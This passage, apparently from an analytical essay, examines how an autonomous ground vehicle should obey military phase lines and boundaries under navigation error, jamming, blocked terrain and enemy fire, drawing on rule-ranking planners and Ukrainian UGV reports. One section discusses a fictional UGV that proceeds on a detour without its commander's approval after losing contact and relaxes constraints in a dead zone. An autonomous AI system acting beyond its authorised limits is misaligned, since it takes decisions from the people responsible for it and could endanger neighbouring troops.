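The margin also keeps growing while the vehicle moves around. If the vehicle drives another 1,000 m east and west across the objective with a 5% error, the margin rises to 464 m and the software has to bring the vehicle back to about 2,540 m. The vehicle slowly backs out of the position it was sent to supply, and after about 3.9 km without a correction it can't stay on any part of the objective.

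One good landmark solves most of this problem. Suppose RED follows a road at 1,500 m, and the vehicle corrects its position to within 10 m (one standard error) as it crosses. Drift then builds up over only 1,200 m before the far edge, and even at 5% drift the margin falls from 309 m to 188 m. A commander who puts a phase line on a recognisable feature therefore also helps the vehicle obey the next line. The report at RED needs no margin. At 5% drift, the vehicle's position there is typically wrong by 40 m or less, so at 5 m/s the report would be early or late by about 8 s or less.

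Someone has to choose the probability. With a 5% error, accepting 95% instead of 99.9% lets the vehicle advance 145 m farther, but about one in 20 vehicles that drive right up to their margin will be over the line. A commander might accept that if BLUE is there only to prevent overextension, but the risk would be too high if friendly artillery is firing just beyond it.

The assumption that errors follow a bell curve is the weakest part of the calculation. In the Munich test, the best method with a rough heading had a median error of 14.1 m and a mean of 19.5 m, which is 38% higher. If errors followed a bell curve with equal spread in both horizontal directions, the mean would be only about 6% higher. Very large errors were evidently more common than the curve predicts, so a margin of 3.09 standard errors would be too small for that method. Spoofing also breaks the assumption, as does a tyre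 slightly larger than the software assumes, which makes every distance estimate too short. An army should therefore test the margin by driving vehicles up to a line many times and counting how often they cross it.

### When the line has moved

A vehicle that has lost its position can stop to keep its position error from growing, but the longer it waits, the more likely its stored lines are to be out of date.

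The Department of the Army expects commanders to adjust boundaries as the situation changes, and Franks moved his limit of advance at least once within a day. A vehicle has to receive each change by radio or satellite. Russia has made this harder in 2026 by deploying powerful jammers against Starlink (South China Morning Post, *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones*, 2026). One such system fills six trailers and can disrupt Starlink over up to 20 km², according to a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications*. That is more than three times the area between the line of departure and BLUE.

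In Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, the commander of the Lava regiment's UGV battalion says that robots with AI depend less on a continuous link such as Starlink. This is true of the steering, but it makes an outdated line more dangerous. When the link fails, a remotely driven robot generally stops being driven, while a self-steering one can carry on for kilometres with the lines it had when it left.

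The harm an outdated line does depends on which way the real line has moved. If the brigade pushes BLUE forward to 3,500 m and the vehicle misses the message, it stops 500 m too early and somebody has to fetch the supplies. If the brigade pulls BLUE back to 2,500 m so that artillery can fire on the ground beyond, a vehicle that still has the old line may drive into the shelling.

The vehicle also has to be able to tell whether the lines are unchanged or a message failed to arrive. Headquarters can send a short confirmation every few minutes with the version number of the current lines, even when nothing has changed. The vehicle should acknowledge each new version so that the staff can see which vehicles still have the old one. The 318th Infantry's superiors at Argentan had no list of which units still had the old orders when they dropped the regiment's mission.

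### Waiting for a release that never comes

An order to halt on RED creates the reverse problem. The vehicle has the right line and stops there, but it cannot move on until someone releases it. If jamming blocks the release, the vehicle stays at 1,500 m while the company it should be resupplying runs low on ammunition 900 m ahead.

A halted vehicle should wait for release by default, unless the order itself gives a time or a condition for moving on. A programmer could let it go on by itself after, say, 30 minutes. That would be reasonable if the halt was there only to keep the column together, but dangerous if the commander was holding the vehicle back while artillery fired on the objective and the firing ran late. Waiting is the safer default because a missed release normally causes only delay, while a wrong one can destroy the vehicle and kill people near it.

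Army orders already attach times and criteria to other control measures. A contact point, where two units have to meet, comes with a date and time. A disengagement line, used to decide when defenders fall back, comes with criteria such as friendly losses or the number of enemy vehicles. An order to an autonomous vehicle could therefore read "halt on RED until released or until 0630". The staff can also arrange a second way to deliver the release, such as through a nearby soldier with a short-range radio. Because the vehicle acknowledges messages, the staff will know to use the second method if no acknowledgment arrives.

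### Keep, shrink or expire

The software needs a setting for how to treat the lines it already has when contact fails. It can keep the last lines it received, immediately restrict the vehicle to a smaller area that the staff chose beforehand, or treat its permission as valid for a fixed time after the last confirmation. In the table, contact fails when the UGV is at 2,900 m, the smaller area ends at 2,500 m, and permission lasts 20 minutes.

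| Setting | What the vehicle does | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last line | Carries on working up to BLUE at 3,000 m | The brigade has pulled BLUE back, and the vehicle stays on ground that friendly artillery is about to hit |
| Shrink the area | Drives back to 2,500 m at once | A short loss of signal interrupts the task, and the enemy can push robots back just by jamming them |
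| Let permission expire | Carries on for up to 20 minutes, then has to be off the ground | If the time is too long, the vehicle follows an outdated line; if it is too short, the vehicle abandons its task while the line still stands |

Keeping the last line received when contact is lost suits quiet sectors where lines rarely move. It is also the default if the programmer doesn't specify a behavior. Shrinking the permitted area is the most cautious setting in theory, but contact near the front can fail many times a day, and a robot that drives back and forth each time exposes itself and drains its batteries. The smaller area may not be safe either, because the staff chose it before they knew what would happen.

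Of the three, only expiry gives headquarters a time after which it can treat the ground as clear. Suppose the brigade pulls BLUE back to 2,500 m and the vehicle, at 2,900 m, does not acknowledge. Driving back 400 m at 5 m/s takes 80 seconds, so the vehicle's software starts the withdrawal two minutes before the permission expires. If the gunners wait until 20 minutes after headquarters' last confirmation, the vehicle should be gone, even though nobody could contact it.

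This works only if the gunners wait, the vehicle can still move, and it leaves before the time is up. A simpler version would halt the vehicle wherever it was at the end of the 20 minutes, possibly at 2,900 m under friendly shells. An enemy who keeps jamming for 20 minutes can still clear the forward ground of robots, though this takes more effort than it would against the shrinking setting. It is a separate problem to decide what the vehicle should do if it is under fire when its permission runs out.

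For BLUE, expiry is the best of the three, and the expiry time should be no longer than the brigade is willing to hold its fire. The lateral boundaries need a different setting because a friendly unit is on the far side of the eastern one, so an expired boundary must never become permission to cross. The vehicle should keep the last boundary it received and stay farther inside it as the confirmation gets older.

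## What should the vehicle do when terrain leaves no permitted route?

A vehicle can have an accurate position and the current lines and still be unable to finish its task without crossing a line it isn't permitted to cross. Suppose a stream crosses the example map from side to side 2,000 m forward, between RED and the objective, and the unit's bridges over it have collapsed. A flood or a minefield across the whole zone would have the same effect. A planner that treats the boundaries as hard constraints then returns no route, because none is feasible. The vehicle still has to do something, and the company on the objective still needs its ammunition.

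### Is there really no route?

Sometimes the planner fails to find a permitted route that exists. ARGUS, the planner by Soares and Grilo, connects the centres of 25 m cells with straight lines. If it stored the stream as an obstacle with a 5 m gap for a bridge, every line might miss the gap, and ARGUS would find no way across the stream even though the bridge was still standing. ARGUS also discards long climbs above a set cumulative gradient, which could rule out a hill the vehicle could only just climb.

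Uncertainty about a vehicle's position can also rule out a route. After travelling 2,000 m by dead reckoning of average accuracy, a vehicle needs a margin of 179 m from the boundary. It therefore cannot use a track 100 m inside the eastern boundary, even though the track belongs to its own unit.

Before reporting that no route exists, the software should search the whole zone again with a finer grid and a new position fix, if it can get one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for road cars. The normal planner tries to satisfy every rule, and a repair program may then try to fix the plan. Another planner looks for the least bad way to break a rule only if both fail. The paper lists three reasons why no compliant route may exist: other road users break the rules, the rules are too strict,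 or the planner has assumed something false. A false assumption could come from a map that shows a fallen bridge as intact.

### Four responses

The vehicle can stop and report. Stopping keeps it within its limits, and a vehicle on the near side of a stream can often wait under cover. "No route" alone is a poor report because it leaves the staff to work out why. The planner can find the reason by removing one rule at a time and searching again. If it finds a 1,200 m route without the eastern boundary but none without the western one, the vehicle can include both results in its message.

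The vehicle can also ask for the boundary to be changed, or for permission to cross it at one place. A useful request includes the stretch of ground, the time and the direction of travel, so that the neighbouring unit can warn its soldiers. That unit may refuse, perhaps because it has mined the far bank, or suggest a better plan, such as collecting the ammunition at the boundary and taking it across the stream itself. This exchange takes time and requires a working communications link.

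A vehicle can break the least important rule without a communications link, and the result depends on how someone ranked the rules beforehand. Some rules, such as a ceiling on the risk of detection or a preferred stopping place, mainly protect the vehicle, and if it breaks one of them, the unit may lose it. A boundary also protects the people on the other side, who had no say in the vehicle's plan.

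Finally, the vehicle can abandon the task and drive back with its load. This may delay a routine water delivery by a few hours. If the vehicle is carrying ammunition that the company needs within the hour, the delivery fails, and if it is carrying a casualty, turning back could be fatal.

An order can combine these responses. The vehicle could halt under cover, send its report and request in one message, and return if nobody answers by a stated time. For an ordinary supply run, this is probably the best default.

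### Breaking as few rules as possible

The idea of letting a vehicle break its least important rules comes from research on self-driving cars. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, considered a car that can reach its destination only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because something blocks its lane. A minimum-violation planner picks the route to the destination that breaks the rules least. If several routes tie, it picks the fastest.

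The planner scores a violation by how much of the trip would have to be cut out for the rest to comply. A car that drives in the wrong direction for 8 s scores 8 on the direction rule, while each crossing of a centre line counts once. Reyes Castro and colleagues put the rules into ranked classes, with staying off the pavement at the top, then not crossing a solid centre line, and driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line in the lowest class. The planner compares two routes on the top class and looks at the next class only if they tie. It will therefore not cross a solid line to avoid driving on the wrong side, however long the car would have to stay there.

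The method was also tested on a golf cart at a university campus in Singapore. At about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane.

The planner works by trying random points, and its plan improves the longer it runs. In one simulation, its route after 60 s scored 28.3 on the lowest class of rules. By 120 s, it had found a much longer route that improved the score to 1.6. In another simulation, an early route crossed a solid line twice and a later one crossed it once. A UGV that acted on an early plan could therefore cross a boundary when another minute of planning would have found a permitted route.

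This planner assumes that reaching the destination takes priority over every rule, so a UGV using it would cross a boundary whenever it had no other way to deliver its load. That assumption suits an army badly, because a commander may well prefer that the load arrives late or not at all.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more general format, which nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, giving 0 if the outcome complies and a higher number for a worse violation. The rulebook also ranks the rules, although it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. When every rule has its own place in a single ranking,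 this orders outcomes the same way as minimum-violation planning.

Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility", because a car may face only bad outcomes and still have to choose one. In one of their tests, two vehicles appeared about 12 m in front of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s. At its maximum braking of 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 13 m to stop. A UGV in front of a collapsed bridge can usually stand still while somebody decides what to do. Its rulebook therefore has to include waiting among the outcomes it compares, and "deliver the load" among the ranked rules.

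In the same test, the wording of the collision rule changed which vehicle the car hit. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more room to brake. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. An army could similarly split "avoid losses" and put protecting a neighbouring unit above protecting the UGV.

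nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability. The example map needs only a handful of rules, so a commander could rank them.

A ranking can also change during a mission. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve the existing order of preference only if it ranks below all the others. A new limit of advance from the brigade would normally rank near the top, where it could reverse a choice the vehicle had already made. The vehicle should then replan from the start and repeat its back brief.

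### A ford just outside the boundary

Suppose the UGV is south of the stream with a load of ammunition, and one bridge still stands, near the western boundary. The route over the bridge is 4,200 m long and lies entirely inside the zone. A ford lies 100 m beyond the eastern boundary. The route through it is 1,200 m long, of which 300 m is outside the zone: 100 m out, 100 m north through the water and 100 m back. At 5 m/s, the ford route takes 4 minutes and the bridge route takes 14.

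A planner with a soft constraint adds a penalty *w* for every metre outside the boundary, so it compares:

ford: 1,200 + 300*w*

bridge: 4,200

The vehicle crosses the boundary whenever *w* is below 10. The ford route has a weighted length of 2,700 with *w* = 5 and 5,700 with *w* = 15. The threshold is the 3,000 m that the ford saves divided by the 300 m outside the boundary, so it applies only to this terrain and rises if the inside route gets longer.

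A planner with strictly ranked rules first compares the metres driven outside the permitted area, then the route's total length. The bridge scores (0, 4,200) and the ford (300, 1,200). Because 0 is less than 300, the vehicle takes the bridge, and would do so even if that route were 40 km long. A planner that searches a grid could do this with little extra work. Halder and colleagues note that standard route searches can compare costs in ranked order if the costs add up along the route, as both of these do.

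The vehicle never crosses the boundary while a route inside it exists, unless a higher-ranked rule excludes that route. If the order puts "deliver within ten minutes" above the boundary, the 14-minute inside route breaks the higher rule, so the planner chooses the ford.

Now suppose the western bridge collapses as well. The table shows what each method does before and after, for planners that have no deadline.

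| Method | Western bridge open | Western bridge gone |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary as a hard constraint | Uses the bridge | Returns no route |
| Penalty *w* below 10 | Crosses to the ford | Crosses to the ford |
| Penalty *w* above 10 | Uses the bridge | Crosses to the ford |
| Strict ranking, delivery above boundary | Uses the bridge | Crosses to the ford |
| Strict ranking, boundary above delivery | Uses the bridge | Stays inside and does not deliver |

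No finite penalty keeps the vehicle inside its boundary once the bridge is gone. With *w* at a million, the ford costs 300,001,200, and the planner still chooses it because it has no other route. A programmer could add the option of not delivering and give it a cost of, say, 10,000. The vehicle would then wait if *w* were above about 29. But its decision to enter the neighbour's ground would depend on two invented numbers, and few commanders could say what either one means.

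The ranked versions depend on whether a commander wants the vehicle to deliver the load or respect the boundary when it cannot do both. For ammunition, the boundary should normally rank higher, so the vehicle should stop and request instructions.

The commander may not want to rank delivery against the boundary in advance, and a rulebook allows for that. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), which applies rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, distinguishes pairs of rules in which one outranks the other, pairs of equal rank, and pairs that cannot be compared. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) adds that an ordinary weighted sum treats all rules as equal in rank. If delivery and the boundary are incomparable, neither plan at the stream beats the other, because waiting breaks the delivery rule and fording breaks the boundary rule.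 Halder and colleagues count such ties as a difficulty, since something still has to pick a plan. At the stream, the tie is useful because the software can treat it as a cue to send the commander both plans, one with no delivery and one with 300 m outside the boundary.

### Why engineers still use weights

Weighted sums are popular because they are fast, and a car may plan its path 10 to 100 times a second. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) states that an exact ranking with k levels takes k + 1 optimisations each time the car plans, while a weighted sum takes one. Engineers usually try to imitate the ranking by spacing the weights far apart, for example 100, 10 and 1.

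Hajieghrary and colleagues worked out when a weighted sum gives the same answer as a strict ranking, for a class of well-behaved problems, and tested their method in a driving simulator with 25 rules. In nine of the eleven kinds of traffic situation that they could calibrate, the weights they calculated were nearly equal across the levels. The usual, widely spaced weights could fail at the bottom of the ranking, where comfort rules were given a weight of 10 but in some situations needed at least about 89. No single weight stayed valid throughout a drive. In the median case, a weight that matched the ranking at one planning step failed to match it at the next. The threshold at the ford changes for a similar reason, because it depends on the routes available at that moment.

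They also show that squaring the penalty, which is common because it makes the mathematics smoother, cannot reproduce the ranking at any finite weight when a rule actually constrains the vehicle. Suppose each metre of depth beyond the boundary saves the vehicle 4 m of driving. With a plain penalty of 5 per metre, crossing always adds more penalty than it saves in distance. With a penalty of *w* times the square of the depth *d*, the net change in distance plus penalty is −4*d* + *wd*², which is lowest at *d* = 2/*w*. That depth is 2 m for *w* = 1 and 0.2 m for *w* = 10, and it stays above zero for any finite *w*, so the vehicle always goes at least slightly over the line.

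Halder and colleagues point out that under strict ranking, a trivial difference on a high-ranked rule makes everything below it irrelevant. If two routes both leave the zone, one for 299 m and the other for 300 m, a strict planner picks the 299 m one even if it takes an hour longer. The paper proposes sorting violations into bands and comparing the bands. Full compliance always has its own band, so even the smallest crossing counts as worse than none. But 299 m and 300 m could fall into the same band, and the planner would then choose by travel time.

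Bands also make a ranking fast to compute, because the planner can write them as the digits of one number, with the most important rule first. In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the rules in order are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. Driving around the obstacle and returning to the lane scores 0, 1 and 1, or 011. Staying in the lane without passing scores 050, and hitting the obstacle scores 140. The planner picks the lowest number, so the car goes around. If staying in the lane ranked above progress, going around would still score 011 but staying in the lane would score 005, and the car would wait. Going around is sensible on a road, but the second order is right for a lane boundary with an infantry company behind it.

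Halder and colleagues compared their planner with the standard method in 1,750 simulated road scenarios. The standard method optimises one rule at a time and carries each result forward as a constraint on the next. It found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced plans of nearly the same quality, but the standard method took 4.9 s on average and their planner took 0.38 s. On a UGV, such a failure could look exactly like a blocked route, so the software should report whether the planner failed or the route is blocked.

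A UGV stopped at a collapsed bridge can take seconds or minutes to choose a route, so its designers have little reason to accept the errors of a weighted sum there, even if the vehicle uses one to steer around rocks.

The planner also needs to measure how serious a crossing is. Censi and colleagues advise against a simple yes-or-no measure for rules that a vehicle may have to break, because it does not favour small violations over large ones. Halder and colleagues found that maximum depth alone cannot distinguish a car that leaves its lane briefly from one that stays out, so they combined depth with duration. For the ford, the planner might count metres and minutes outside the boundary. Neither measure would distinguish a path past the neighbour's machine gun from one along a quiet road behind his position.

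### The casualty and the fallen tree

An ammunition vehicle can usually wait at the stream, but a vehicle carrying a badly wounded soldier, like the fictional UGV in *Meaningful Human Command*, may not have time. The UGV's story illustrates a proposal that commanders give such machines an intent and limits instead of supervising each action.

A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a nearby soldier unconscious, bleeding and in need of immediate surgery. Headquarters refuses to send aircraft because of enemy air defences, and carrying the casualty out on foot would take more soldiers from the fight. The commander turns to a UGV, which proposes three routes. One is fast but crosses open ground, where the vehicle could also draw fire on the rest of the unit. Another runs partly under trees, where debris often blocks the way.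 The third is steep, narrow and well hidden, but might exhaust the vehicle's energy. The commander chooses the route under the trees, puts concealment ahead of speed, and instructs the UGV to "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time.

The trail is drier than expected and the UGV raises a lot of dust, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3% to the travel time. The UGV reports the change, and the commander agrees.

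Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The UGV is too big to get past in the time available, and the detour adds 7% to the journey. It sends a message giving the length of the detour and the added risk of mechanical failure, and reporting that the casualty is stable. The message does not get through, so the UGV queues a second one saying it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead immediately, then starts the detour. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway around and replies with approval. The UGV reaches the field hospital, where medics take the soldier into surgery.

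The order was ambiguous on two points. It told the UGV to notify the commander and recommend something, but did not require it to wait for an answer. On a literal reading, the UGV tried to comply and the radio failed, yet the story treats the detour as unapproved until the commander confirms it. The order also did not specify whether the time lost to the dust counts towards the 5%. If it does, the detour brings the total to 9 or 10%. A commander could settle both points in one sentence, such as "count all delays, and if you cannot reach me, go ahead up to 10%".

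Going ahead was still reasonable. The story does not give the length of the trip, but if it was an hour, the limit was 3 minutes and the detour took 4 minutes 12 seconds. Waiting two minutes for a reply would have added more delay than the 72 seconds by which the detour exceeded the limit. The UGV had the relevant information, including the casualty's condition and the length of the detour. Most of the risk also fell on the vehicle and the soldier it was carrying, and the commander had already weighed the risk to both when choosing the route. However, the story is fiction, so the commander's approval is not evidence that a real vehicle could judge such a situation as well.

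### Would this work for a boundary?

The 5% limit concerns time. If the way around the tree adds the same 7% but runs 100 m beyond the eastern boundary of the example map, where another unit holds the ground, the case for going ahead is much weaker.

Slightly exceeding a time limit usually does little harm, but crossing a boundary can be dangerous within a few metres, because soldiers on the other side do not expect a vehicle from that direction. The UGV can calculate its delay, but it cannot know where the neighbouring unit has laid mines or which path that unit's machine guns cover. Unlike a human driver, it also cannot explain itself to the first soldier it meets.

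Late approval is also worth much less at a boundary. In the story, the commander's reply arrives partway through the detour, and nothing has gone wrong in the meantime. If the detour had crossed a boundary, the vehicle would already be on the neighbour's ground by then. The commander could not have approved the crossing alone, and if the radio cannot reach the UGV's own commander, the neighbour has probably had no warning either.

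The most dangerous part of the story to copy is its rule for losing contact. In the dead zone, the UGV has more freedom and may relax some of the commander's constraints to complete the mission. If the same rule applied to boundaries, an enemy with a jammer could cause robots to drive into neighbouring units' areas.

The vehicle should therefore stay within the boundary when the link fails, but it does not have to wait beside the tree while the casualty gets worse. It has been sending regular updates, so its log shows where the link last worked. It can drive back to that point, report the casualty's condition and ask for permission to cross, and the commander can call the neighbour. If the point is 300 m back, the round trip takes two minutes at 5 m/s.

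Better still, the commander can arrange the crossing before the UGV leaves. Debris was a known problem on this route, so the commander could have asked the neighbour for use of a 150 m wide strip along the boundary for the next hour, and the neighbour could have warned his soldiers. The planner would then treat the strip as permitted ground, with the same 5% limit as anywhere else.

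## What should the vehicle do when enemy action makes it dangerous to stay within the lines?

The UGV at the collapsed bridge could wait safely while people decided what it should do, but waiting under fire is dangerous. McMaster drove past his limit at 73 Easting because he expected that stopping in front of the enemy would get people killed. A UGV with nobody aboard can apparently obey the line and take the damage. That is a good default, but whether it is right in a given case depends on what the vehicle is carrying, who is relying on it and what the unit does when it loses one.

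### Halt, withdraw, continue or disable

A vehicle under fire can stay within the lines and halt, withdraw along the route it has already driven, continue its task, or disable itself. To disable itself, it would erase its stored map, lock any weapon and cut power to its motors, so that the enemy gains less by capturing it. The map should be erased because it shows the boundaries between units, where an attacker might look for a weak spot. The software should erase the map first and cut power to the motors last, since a vehicle that cannot drive is much harder to bring back.

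| Situation | Halt | Withdraw along the route driven | Continue inside the lines | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on a vehicle at BLUE | Poor in the open | Usually best, as far as the nearest cover | Possible sideways, but not north | Only if it cannot move and enemy soldiers are close |
| Attack from across the eastern boundary | Good behind a bank, but little help against drones | Good if the route leads away from the boundary | Good if the exposed stretch is short | More likely, as the enemy may cut the route back |
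| Enemy blocking the whole zone | Good out of sight, while the vehicle reports | Best if nobody answers | Likely to hand the enemy the load | If the enemy closes in from behind as well |
| Retreat towards the rear boundary | Good under cover, short of the boundary | Good up to the boundary | Leaves the vehicle alone in front of the enemy | If the enemy arrives before anyone can let the vehicle through |

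The most likely attacker at BLUE is a drone. Russian drones destroy most of the UGVs that Ukraine loses, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, and a stationary vehicle is an easy target. *UGV operator of "Asgard" crew dodged Russian FPV drone* describes how an operator in Ukraine's 66th Mechanised Brigade moved a Termit out of a drone's path at the last moment and then delivered its supplies. But moving does not always help. In *Ukrainian drone attacks Russian UAV and saves wounded soldier from strike*, a drone hit a moving evacuation UGV, and a second drone targeted the wounded soldier before a Ukrainian drone pilot intercepted it.

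BLUE forbids only movement north, so the UGV can evade without crossing it, using the 300 m between the line and the objective and most of the zone's width. It should go to what the Department of the Army calls an alternate position, which covers the same ground as the primary position and is used when the primary becomes untenable. For a UGV watching the ground north of BLUE from 2,950 m, the staff could store a hedge at 2,800 m with the same view as the alternate position. Crossing would help only if the nearest cover lay north of the line, where friendly gunners expect nobody.

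If the UGV is attacked from across its eastern boundary, it should usually move west. Retracing its route may be a bad choice if the route runs parallel to the boundary, since the attacker can then fire along its whole length. The shots may also come from the neighbouring unit, if it has mistaken the UGV for an enemy vehicle. The software probably cannot tell who is firing, but moving away from the boundary is the right response in both cases.

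If the enemy holds the full width of the zone between RED and the objective, the vehicle has no permitted route, as happened with the stream, but an enemy can block the way on purpose. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, warned that an intelligent opponent could exploit robots that react to what they sense in simple, fixed ways. If the UGV turned into the neighbour's area whenever it met fire, a few shots from the west would drive it towards the neighbour's machine guns.

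The enemy may also block only part of the zone. The Army handles this with bypass criteria, which are set by a higher headquarters and state what size of enemy force a unit may go around and under what conditions. A supply UGV's order could let it go around any group of up to three enemy soldiers, provided it stays inside the boundaries and reports the group. Reconnaissance units that find the enemy keep watching unless their survival is at risk or their commander orders otherwise, so a scouting UGV has this duty too. It could pull back once a drone had taken over the watching.

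A retreat can bring the vehicle to the rear boundary of its zone, which it has not had to consider before. Suppose this boundary runs 1,000 m south of the line of departure, and another unit has dug in behind it. If the attack fails and the UGV pulls back, it approaches that unit from the enemy's direction, perhaps with the enemy close behind. Army units cross in this direction by a rearward passage of lines, going through the other unit's positions at a passage point the commander has chosen and using a cleared lane if there are mines in the way. For linkups, in which two friendly forces meet, the Army also wants agreed recognition signals, such as vehicle markings, panels or light patterns. A UGV would need the point, lane, time and signal in its order. Without them, it should stop under cover short of the boundary.

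### Can a robot afford to obey where a crew cannot?

NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that the UGV is "a hunk of iron." Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, quotes the company's commander, Zinkevych, making the same point: "Robots do not bleed." Young and Kott also expected armies to sacrifice small robots, though they thought designers might give larger, more expensive ones some self-preservation. Ukraine's UGVs cost between about $1,000 and $64,000 each, according to UNIAN, and a platoon commander there says the expense is significant when his side loses three or four in a week.

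A comparison of expected losses puts the argument to the test. A vehicle choosing between halting and crossing should cross only if:

(chance of loss when halting − chance of loss when crossing) × value at risk > chance of harming friendly troops × that harm

The left side is the expected loss that crossing prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it causes to other people. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy has an 80% chance of destroying a vehicle that halts and a 30% chance of destroying one that crosses. Crossing has a 1% chance of harming friendly troops, and that harm counts as 100. An empty UGV worth 1 should halt, because crossing prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 but causes an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 = 1. A crewed vehicle worth 50 should cross, because crossing prevents an expected loss of 25 and the expected harm is the same. The two sides are equal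 for a vehicle worth 2.

A UGV can harm friendly troops even if it never fires. Friendly soldiers who shoot at it may give away their position, and gunners may stop firing on the enemy to avoid hitting it. It can also attract the enemy's attention to troops nearby. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* reports that Russian forces noticed activity when a UGV brought supplies to a wounded Ukrainian soldier hiding with two Russian prisoners. They attacked with artillery and drones, and one of the prisoners died. A UGV that shelters beside a neighbouring unit's trench could also draw fire onto the soldiers there.

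The formula leaves out withdrawal, which is often safer than halting and breaks no rule. Suppose that a vehicle withdrawing inside the lines has a 40% chance of loss, again as an illustration. Its expected losses are then:

| Response | Chance of loss | Empty vehicle worth 1 | Crewed vehicle worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Withdraw inside the lines | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Cross | 0.3 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 15 + 1 = 16 |

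The empty UGV should withdraw. The crewed vehicle should still cross, but the break-even value has risen from 2 to 10. If good cover behind the crewed vehicle cut the chance of loss during withdrawal below 32%, it should withdraw too.

The argument for obedience is weaker if soldiers go out to fetch the robots they lose. Dagens describes soldiers of Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade retrieving disabled UGVs near Pokrovsk, and the brigade says it does not leave them in the grey zone, the contested ground between the two sides. In UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV*, a soldier takes a recovery vehicle into the danger zone and loads an immobilised UGV onto it. Suppose soldiers always attempt a recovery, and each attempt has a 5% chance of a loss worth 50. Losing the "empty" UGV then means an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5. Crossing instead of halting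 now avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75, which is more than the risk of 1, so under the formula the UGV should cross.

A commander can prevent this by ordering in advance that nobody goes out for an empty vehicle. An army that wants its robots to obey lines under fire has to be willing to lose some of them. The commander can also send another robot to recover the vehicle. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* describes a team that used a second UGV, nicknamed "Mr. Hook", to tow a broken-down one home after several attempts to latch on.

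### Wounded passengers and people who depend on the vehicle

A UGV might drive out with a load worth little more than itself and come back with a person aboard. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reports that the same class of UGV, and sometimes the same vehicle, carries ammunition, wounded soldiers and civilians within a week. Whoever loads a casualty has to record that a person is aboard, or the software will keep treating the vehicle as expendable. Once that is recorded, the software should also rule out disabling the vehicle.

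If the passenger counts for as much as the crew in the example, crossing is better than halting by the same 25 to 1. The risk to friendly troops is probably higher than 1%, however, because the UGV cannot explain what it is doing to the neighbour's soldiers. At 10%, crossing risks 10, which is still less than it saves compared with halting but more than the 0.1 × 50 = 5 it saves compared with withdrawing, so the vehicle should withdraw. It will often be doing so already, since a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier is normally heading for the rear.

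The chance of loss must cover the passenger as well as the machine. A casualty can die because a detour takes too long, even if the UGV is undamaged, and can also survive a hit that wrecks the UGV. Modern War Institute reports that the soldier in the 64 km evacuation travelled in an armoured capsule designed to protect him from dropped munitions and shell fragments. According to UNIAN, the wounded do not always agree to ride on a UGV, and they could reasonably ask what it will do if someone shoots at it before they decide.

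Soldiers may depend on an uncrewed vehicle. The Zmiy, a Ukrainian mine-clearing UGV, costs about $20,000 and can keep pace with an infantry assault at 4 km/h. If it halts halfway through a minefield, the soldiers following it are stuck in the open, and its price is a small part of the loss. It should generally keep clearing its lane under fire for as long as it can. The soldiers' dependence on it is seldom a reason to leave the zone, because they need a path to their own objective. The decision is harder when a supply run is blocked. If a company will be overrun without the ammunition, a detour through the neighbouring unit's area may be worth the danger.

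### Why the odds are hard to know

Nobody at the vehicle has reliable figures to put into the formula. The Lowy Institute reports that, according to one Ukrainian officer, UGVs fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions because of Russian drones and rough ground. That overall rate does not separate the vehicles that halted under fire from those that kept moving, and a robot's odds can change within seconds when a drone appears. Published videos are also a poor guide, because a brigade is more likely to release a clip of a UGV that escaped.

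The chance of harming friendly troops is even harder to estimate, because the vehicle rarely has information on where the neighbouring unit's soldiers are or whether anyone has warned them.

Uncertainty matters less for an empty UGV, because crossing can never save more than the vehicle's full value. If the expected harm to friendly troops is at least that much, the vehicle should stay inside the lines whatever its own odds are. With a passenger worth 50, the decision depends more on the estimates. At a 1% chance of harm to friendly troops, crossing is better than halting if it improves the chance of survival by more than 2 percentage points, but at a 20% chance of harm the improvement must be more than 40 points. A vehicle under attack cannot estimate either figure that precisely, so the staff should settle as much as possible before it leaves.

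### Writing the conditions for leaving into the order

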